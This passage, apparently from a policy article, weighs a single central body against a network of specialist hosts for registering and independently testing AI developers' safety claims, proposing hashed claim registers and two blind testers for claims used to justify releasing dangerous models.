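A single body could apply the same standard to every developer and notice problems common to several of them. It could also keep one complete register of claims, so a developer could not tell different evaluators different things. But one break-in could expose every company's secrets, and a change of government could disrupt the work. Kahn reports that the head of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing centre, resigned in July after about three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice because he had once worked for Anthropic.

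Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore prefer a network of hosts. Biologists would review claims about biological weapons, for example, and computer security experts would review claims about hacking. Several hosts could work at once, and the loss of one would not stop the others. Because hosts might apply different standards, the conference's panel would compare a sample of their statements and publish how closely they agreed.

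Registration works best in one central office, and so does assigning evaluators, because developers then can't shop around for their own. Testing is better spread among several organisations with different skills. The central office could hold dated hashes of the claims and evidence while the testers keep the dangerous material, so a thief who broke into the office would find little of use.

Spreading the tests out costs more, and there are already too few testers, so most claims would get only one tester. For claims that a developer uses to justify releasing a dangerous model, the central office should assign two testers and have them publish separate conclusions, each written without seeing the other's. If the two disagreed, readers would learn how uncertain the evidence was, which a single agreed report can hide.
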